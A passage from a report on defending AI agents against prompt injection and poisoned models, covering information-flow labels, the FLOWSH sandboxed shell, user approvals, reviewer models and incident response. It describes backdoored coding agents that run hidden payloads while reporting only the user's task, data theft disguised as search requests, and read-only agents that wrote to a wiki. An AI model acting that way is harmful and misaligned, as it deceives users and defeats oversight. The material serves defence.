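Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent is misleading, because many real products ask the user before taking any consequential action. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Adding labels, so that it asked only when an action broke a policy, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the team's new agent, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1%.

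PRUDENTIA adds two things to FIDES. It gives the planner the policies that apply, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. It also lets the user endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks an injection in that email, the software will treat the injection as trusted too.

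On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, injections diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the website. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. However, WASP suits this kind of defence unusually well because its users ask only for a comment or an upvote, which the agent can provide without reading what strangers have written.

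### Sandboxes and the command line

Labels are harder to track on a command line, where a short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files and contacts several servers. Developers often run such commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. An allow-list names the permitted addresses.

A sandbox protects what is outside it regardless of what the model writes, but only if someone turns it on and sets suitable limits. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users of the agent OpenClaw have to enable its sandbox themselves, and quotes documentation that describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

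Fixed limits also can't adjust to what the agent has read. Visiting a public website is harmless unless the web address contains a secret. Dongol shows that an agent can leak a secret even under a strict allow-list. Suppose the list permits one newsletter site, and an injection tells the agent to visit that site if a secret number is zero and a forbidden site otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the permitted visit took place learns whether the number is zero.

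*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command line that uses labels to make these decisions. FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox instead of trying to predict what it will do. It records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, then combines their labels. The command's changes to files go into a temporary layer, and FLOWSH makes them permanent only if the policy allows them or the user approves. It checks network requests before they leave, since nobody can take them back afterwards.

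Every network request counts as sending data, even one that only asks for a web page. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki. FLOWSH also stores labels with the files. If an agent saves a stranger's text in its notes, the notes still count as untrusted in later sessions, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions that the agent will trust later.

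Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, 19 attacks and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They assumed the worst about the model: once an injection reached it, the attacker dictated everything it wrote. These are the results when no user was available to approve anything:

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
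|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 0% | 61.8% |

The standard sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's settings, completed more of both kinds of task than FLOWSH and stopped all but one of the attacks. That attack, which changed a settings file for a code editor, worked all three times. The strict sandbox was just as secure as FLOWSH but almost useless for command-line work.

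FLOWSH's failures on the office tasks support Willison's warning. It completed all 24 runs of tasks that didn't combine untrusted data with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. When a user could approve blocked actions, it completed 21 of those 27. So the labels let an agent work freely on most safe combinations, but a decision is still needed when all three of Willison's conditions are present.

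With the protection, tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens than in the lax sandbox. A single command took 0.4 to 1 second instead of less than a tenth of a second. FLOWSH also stops every program when its command ends, so a server can't keep running in the background. This caused about a quarter of FLOWSH's failures on Terminal-Bench when a user was available. FLOWSH can also be too cautious. If a command reads a secret file and then contacts a website, FLOWSH treats the request as influenced by the secret, even if it wasn't.

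### What a confirmation is worth

Almost all these designs ask a person when their rules don't settle a case. With a user available, FLOWSH completed 88.2% of the office tasks and asked 1.2 times per completed task. The lax sandbox, which asked about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe, completed 96.1% and asked 6.7 times per completed task. At 20 completed office tasks a day, that is about 24 questions with FLOWSH and 134 with the lax sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, FLOWSH asked 0.4 times per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the lax sandbox.

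In these tests, the "user" was a program that rejected every action caused by an attack and approved everything else. Kolluri and colleagues make a similar assumption when they report that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Real users are less reliable. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, but the falling attention is a problem for any design that relies on a person to catch a rare attack.

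Asking the user less often should help. In 39 of the 45 runs in which an injection reached the model, FLOWSH's first question was about the attack itself, so the user hadn't already clicked through harmless requests. Some products now have another AI model decide instead. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Willison reports that Anthropic made it the default on several plans in 2026. Having a model decide reduces interruptions, but it is a model-level defence.

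When a user approves a message, the software should permit only that exact message to that recipient. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injection uses that permission first to send private data, and the software then blocks the reply the user wanted. With the stricter permission, an injection could at most send the approved reply early. Even that would leak a little, since an attacker who knows when the reply should have arrived could tell whether the private data happened to match it.

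The request for approval also has to give the user enough information to decide. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent reads a malicious research paper and asks to install a program the paper recommends. The command looks ordinary, and the user has already approved several like it. FLOWSH would instead warn that running the program could change protected files and send a confidential document to an unknown server. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether such warnings improve people's decisions.

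For the report in Bob's email, a useful warning would show that the address came from Bob's message and belongs to someone outside the firm. The user would still have to find out whether Bob meant to include it, probably by phoning him.

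## What surrounding controls can do when the model itself is poisoned

Designs such as CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the planner, but they still depend on the planner to write a suitable program. If someone has poisoned the planner, the user's own request can trigger the attack.

### The compromised planner

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to set up a project in a folder whose path contains the company's name. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a path like this was enough to make a poisoned agent download and run an attacker's script. Nobody has tested that backdoor inside CaMeL, but the design suggests that the planner would read only the employee's request, as intended, and still write a program with an extra line that runs the attacker's command. The quarantined model would not help, because the request contains no untrusted text.

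Labels can also miss a harmful command that comes from the model's weights. FIDES requires trusted data for consequential actions, but the weights have no label, and everything in the planner's conversation here is trusted. A developer could treat everything the planner writes as untrusted, but the policy would then block every consequential action or send it to a person for approval.

Rules that restrict who may receive secret data work better against a poisoned model. If only the firm's staff may receive a report, the software blocks a message to an outsider whether the address came from a web page or from a poisoned planner. FLOWSH might also limit the damage from a downloaded script, since the script would count as untrusted. But a command that deletes the user's project needs no outside data, so it would probably count as trusted.

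### Microsoft's research on coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned about poisoned coding agents. Three of them also worked with Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) on *Kerkoporta*, which builds such an attack and measures it in real coding tools. The attacker in that study fine-tunes and publishes an open-weight model, then has no further control over who uses it or how.

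The team used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, which are small enough to run on ordinary computers. The researchers first recorded the steps a larger Qwen model took to solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code. They then altered copies of some recordings so that a trigger word appeared in a tool's output and the agent responded with a harmful tool call. They paired each altered recording with a matching clean one without the trigger, so that the models would learn to react only to the trigger.

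The researchers tested three payloads. One deleted the project folder, one sent every command run in the user's terminal to the attacker, and one let the attacker connect to the machine. With the last two, the agent also finished the user's task. In the paper's example, the user asks for a list of leftover to-do notes, and the agent's final reply mentions only the notes.

The attack succeeded far more often with more poison. On five public code repositories that were not in the training data, 600 poisoned recordings gave average attack success rates of 33% to 63%, depending on the model and payload. With 1,200, the range was 84% to 95%. The team tried 240 or fewer with only one payload, and the rate was zero. The 1,200 recordings made up a quarter of the training set, including the matching clean ones. An outsider would find it hard to contribute that much to somebody else's dataset.

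Fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding, so the attackers added a short stage of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks:

| | Clean model | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights: TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights: SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 4 billion weights: attack success | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
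| 9 billion weights: TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights: SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9 billion weights: attack success | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that this stage recovers most or all of the lost ability, which is fair for the smaller model. The larger model recovers only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded, so a careful buyer who compared it with the original would see that it finished fewer tasks, but would probably blame poor fine-tuning.

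The backdoor also worked in coding tools that weren't used to make the training recordings. In one comparison, the two models' attack success rates were 97% and 91% in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in an open-source tool called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. In another version, the trigger word worked only when a particular Claude Code tool was also present. A company that tested that version in Pi, or in Claude Code without that tool, would not have found the attack.

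For this reason, Syros and colleagues recommend testing a model in the same software that will run it. They also call for more attention to provenance, behavioural screening, sandboxing and least privilege, but they didn't measure how well any of these stops their backdoor.

Their results suggest that a simple scan of the model's written reasoning would easily catch this attack. The poisoned recordings had the model mention the trigger and the payload in that reasoning, and when the researchers left this out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. The scan might miss later attacks, though, because other researchers have already trained poisoned models whose reasoning looks harmless.

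### Data theft that looks like a search

A poisoned agent can also steal data with tools it is supposed to use. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The triggers were everyday words from a particular field, such as "memory" and "care" in a question from someone looking after a relative with Alzheimer's disease. When these words appeared, the agent read its stored information about the user, encoded it, and put it in the web address of what looked like a search request. The request went to the attacker's server, which returned a useful answer.

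The backdoor activated on over 94% of triggered questions in every configuration. Triggers of two or three words activated it on 0.3% or less of general questions, and scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. The low rate on general questions is little evidence of how often the backdoor would activate for caregivers, who would use the trigger words all the time.

Zhang and Pei then added two commercial-style filters that screen search results for injections. When the attacker's replies contained only relevant information, at least 98.8% got through. These replies contained nothing harmful for the filters to catch. The stolen data had already left in the request, which the filters didn't examine. When the replies also contained subtle hints meant to draw out more personal details, 81% to 87% still got through.

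The study recommends controls on outgoing requests instead: a list of approved servers, limits on how much data a request can carry, and checks for long encoded strings. It also suggests that no agent should be able to read private memory and send arbitrary requests in the same task, which is close to Willison's rule against combining dangerous abilities. Zhang and Pei leave testing these controls to later work.

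### Repairing a build

The controls are easier to compare on a single task. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the firm's build, the process that turns source code into a working program, is failing. A library released a new version overnight, and the right repair is to change one line so that the build uses the old version. The agent runs on a poisoned model, and the project's path contains the trigger. The agent makes the repair, but it may also run an attacker's command, steal data or add a flaw to the code.

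The firm first puts the agent in a sandbox with only a copy of the project, and discards the sandbox afterwards. If the agent deletes the project or installs something that spies on the terminal, the firm loses very little. This assumes that the sandbox has no access to anything valuable and that the software around the model is sound. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a September 2026 flaw in which four major coding agents never checked that the plugin code they had fetched matched the version reviewers had approved. A malicious plugin running outside the sandbox could do anything the developer can. Even a perfect sandbox can't protect the firm from harmful code in the repair itself, because the repaired code has to leave the sandbox to be used.

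Blocking network access stops the agent from fetching the attacker's script or sending data away. The block has to cover incoming connections too, because one of Microsoft's payloads waits for the attacker to connect. But builds usually download libraries, so the firm will probably allow the public package registry. An attacker can publish a malicious package there and train the model to install it. Even familiar packages can be unsafe. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft package on Python's public registry stole cloud and build credentials as soon as Python started. The firm could allow only packages it has reviewed, but then a repair that needs a new version has to wait for review.

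The agent also needs a credential to save its repair. This credential might expire after 15 minutes and work for only one project, so a thief would have little time to use it and couldn't reach the firm's other code. But a poisoned model can misuse the credential during the repair, without stealing it. A short lifetime also doesn't protect other secrets the agent can reach. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) found that a Claude Code add-on for automated builds could expose a project's secrets when the agent read strangers' comments, even though the add-on could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands. A poisoned model might reach the same secrets without a comment prompting it.

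A command allow-list might permit the compiler, the test program and the package installer. It would block a direct command to download and run a script, but build tools run whatever commands the project's build files contain. The agent can write the attacker's command into a build file and then start the build, which the list permits. For most tasks, the firm could forbid changes to build files, but here the agent has to repair them.

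Human review works best on small changes. Reviewers should be suspicious if a one-line fix arrives with 40 other changed lines. But they usually see only the changed code and the agent's summary, and neither shows a command that ran during the session without changing the code. To catch such a command, they would need a separate record of the agent's commands and time to read it. If the agent asks for approval before each command, reviewers may tire of the requests and approve commands they should reject.

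Automated tests catch changes that break something they cover, provided that the agent can't edit the tests and the flaw shows up in ordinary use. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers let coding agents rewrite their own tools to score better on poisoned benchmarks. On tasks where a safe function would have been enough, the resulting agents read configuration files with permissive functions, which can let a malicious file run code. Both kinds of function give the same result with a normal file, so a test would pass. A security scanner could flag this mistake because it is well known, but a flaw in the firm's own rules about who may see an invoice would be much harder to recognise.

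Running the tests also runs the agent's code. If the firm does this on a server that holds its deployment keys, code that was harmless in the sandbox can steal the keys, so the tests need their own sandbox.

Together, these controls would stop or contain most commands a poisoned model might run. They do much less against a subtle flaw in code that the firm wants to keep. Banerjee gives the example of a model that recognises a US government codebase and inserts vulnerabilities only there. AISLE's experiment with the Linux kernel showed that fine-tuning can plant something similar. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, so their work leaves open whether poisoned web pages could plant flaws tailored to each codebase.

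### Which controls help against which harms

| Harm | Sandbox and blocked network | Short-lived credentials | Command allow-list | Human review | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command execution | Strong: confines the damage | Limit what a command can reach | Partial: build files get around it | Only if the reviewer sees the commands | Little help |
| Data theft | Strong, unless an allowed address can carry data out | Limit what there is to steal | Partial: permitted tools may send data | Only before the data leaves | Can flag encoded data in requests |
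| Flawed code | None once the firm uses the code | None | None | Catches obvious flaws | Catch tested behaviour and known mistakes |
| Biased advice | None | None | None | Only if the reader knows the subject | Work where facts are settled, as in medicine |

A poisoned coding agent that always recommends one company's database breaks no permission rule. A firm could look for such a bias by asking the agent the same question with the company names swapped, or by consulting someone with no connection to the model. Both checks take effort, and somebody has to suspect a bias first.

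### Checking with a second model

Another model could review the agent's commands and code more cheaply than a person. How much this helps depends on whether the two models are likely to fail together. Let $p$ be the chance that the working model has a certain backdoor, $r$ the chance that the reviewing model has it too if the first one does, and $m$ the chance that a clean reviewer misses the harmful action. If a poisoned reviewer always approves, the chance that a triggered attack gets through is

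$$p\,[\,r+(1-r)m\,]$$

If $p=1\%$, $m=10\%$ and the backdoors are independent, $r$ is also 1%, and the attack gets through in about one case in 920, compared with one in 100 without a reviewer. If the models share much of their training data and $r$ is 50%, the second model still helps, but much less, and the attack gets through in about one case in 180.

Nobody has measured $r$ for commercial models. It could be high for poison that comes from the web, because developers collect many of the same pages and Hu and colleagues' poison worked without being tailored to a particular model. But the models in that study all had the same basic design and training corpus, and two companies with different filters and post-training might get quite different results.

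A reviewer with the same poison might also still reject the attack, because the backdoor makes a model write a command when it sees the trigger, and judging that command is a different task. Poison that describes the command as a normal setup step might affect the judgement too, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this. A firm can reduce the risk by hiding the likely trigger from the reviewer. For example, it could replace the company's name in file paths and ask only whether the command downloads and runs unknown code. An ordinary program can check this in simple cases, with no risk of shared poison.

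A reviewer model from another developer is more likely to work against a backdoor planted in a single downloaded model, as in Microsoft's study. It is less useful if one of the models was trained on the other's outputs, or if both come from the same base model.

Models can also inspect another model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits. The editing technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The finding is encouraging for that kind of tampering, but ordinary training changes far more weights at once, so a backdoor from poisoned data may not stand out in the same way.

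### After the discovery

A firm that discovers a backdoor has to work out what the agent did while the firm trusted it. It can't rely on the agent's own summaries, which can leave out the harmful step. Ordinary software should record every command, file change and network request, along with the exact version of the model, and store the records where the agent can't alter them. Once investigators know one sign of the attack, such as the attacker's server address, they can search the records for its other appearances.

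The records should include what the agent downloaded as well as the command that fetched it. An attacker like the one in Hu and colleagues' study can change the script at any time, so an investigator who visits the address a month later might find an empty page.

Some damage is easy to undo. The firm can restore files from a copy made before the first suspicious action, cancel every credential the agent could have read, and block the attacker's server. It can't take back stolen data. It also has to decide what to do about code the agent wrote. An agent that made 30 changes a day for 60 working days leaves 1,800 to check, and any of them may contain a flaw unrelated to the command that exposed the backdoor. Reviewers could start with changes to logins, payments and the build. The agent's changes are easier to find if the firm labelled each change with the model that wrote it.

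The firm should replace the model rather than try to train the backdoor out. In Microsoft's study, further training on useful tasks left the attack about as effective as before. That training wasn't designed to remove the backdoor, and training on more clean data does weaken some backdoors. But a firm that knows one trigger can test only for that one, and the model may have others.

The choice of replacement depends on where the poison came from. If it came from one downloaded checkpoint, the original developer's version should be free of it. However, a firm cannot always confirm that it has the original, because few publishers have adopted model signing, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports. If the poison came from pretraining data, the developer's older and smaller models may have it too, and the developer may need to remove the poisoned documents and pretrain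 again. That could take months, so a firm with important work should be able to switch to another developer's model in the meantime. The firm should also discard the old agent's saved notes and any session recordings it had planned to use for training.
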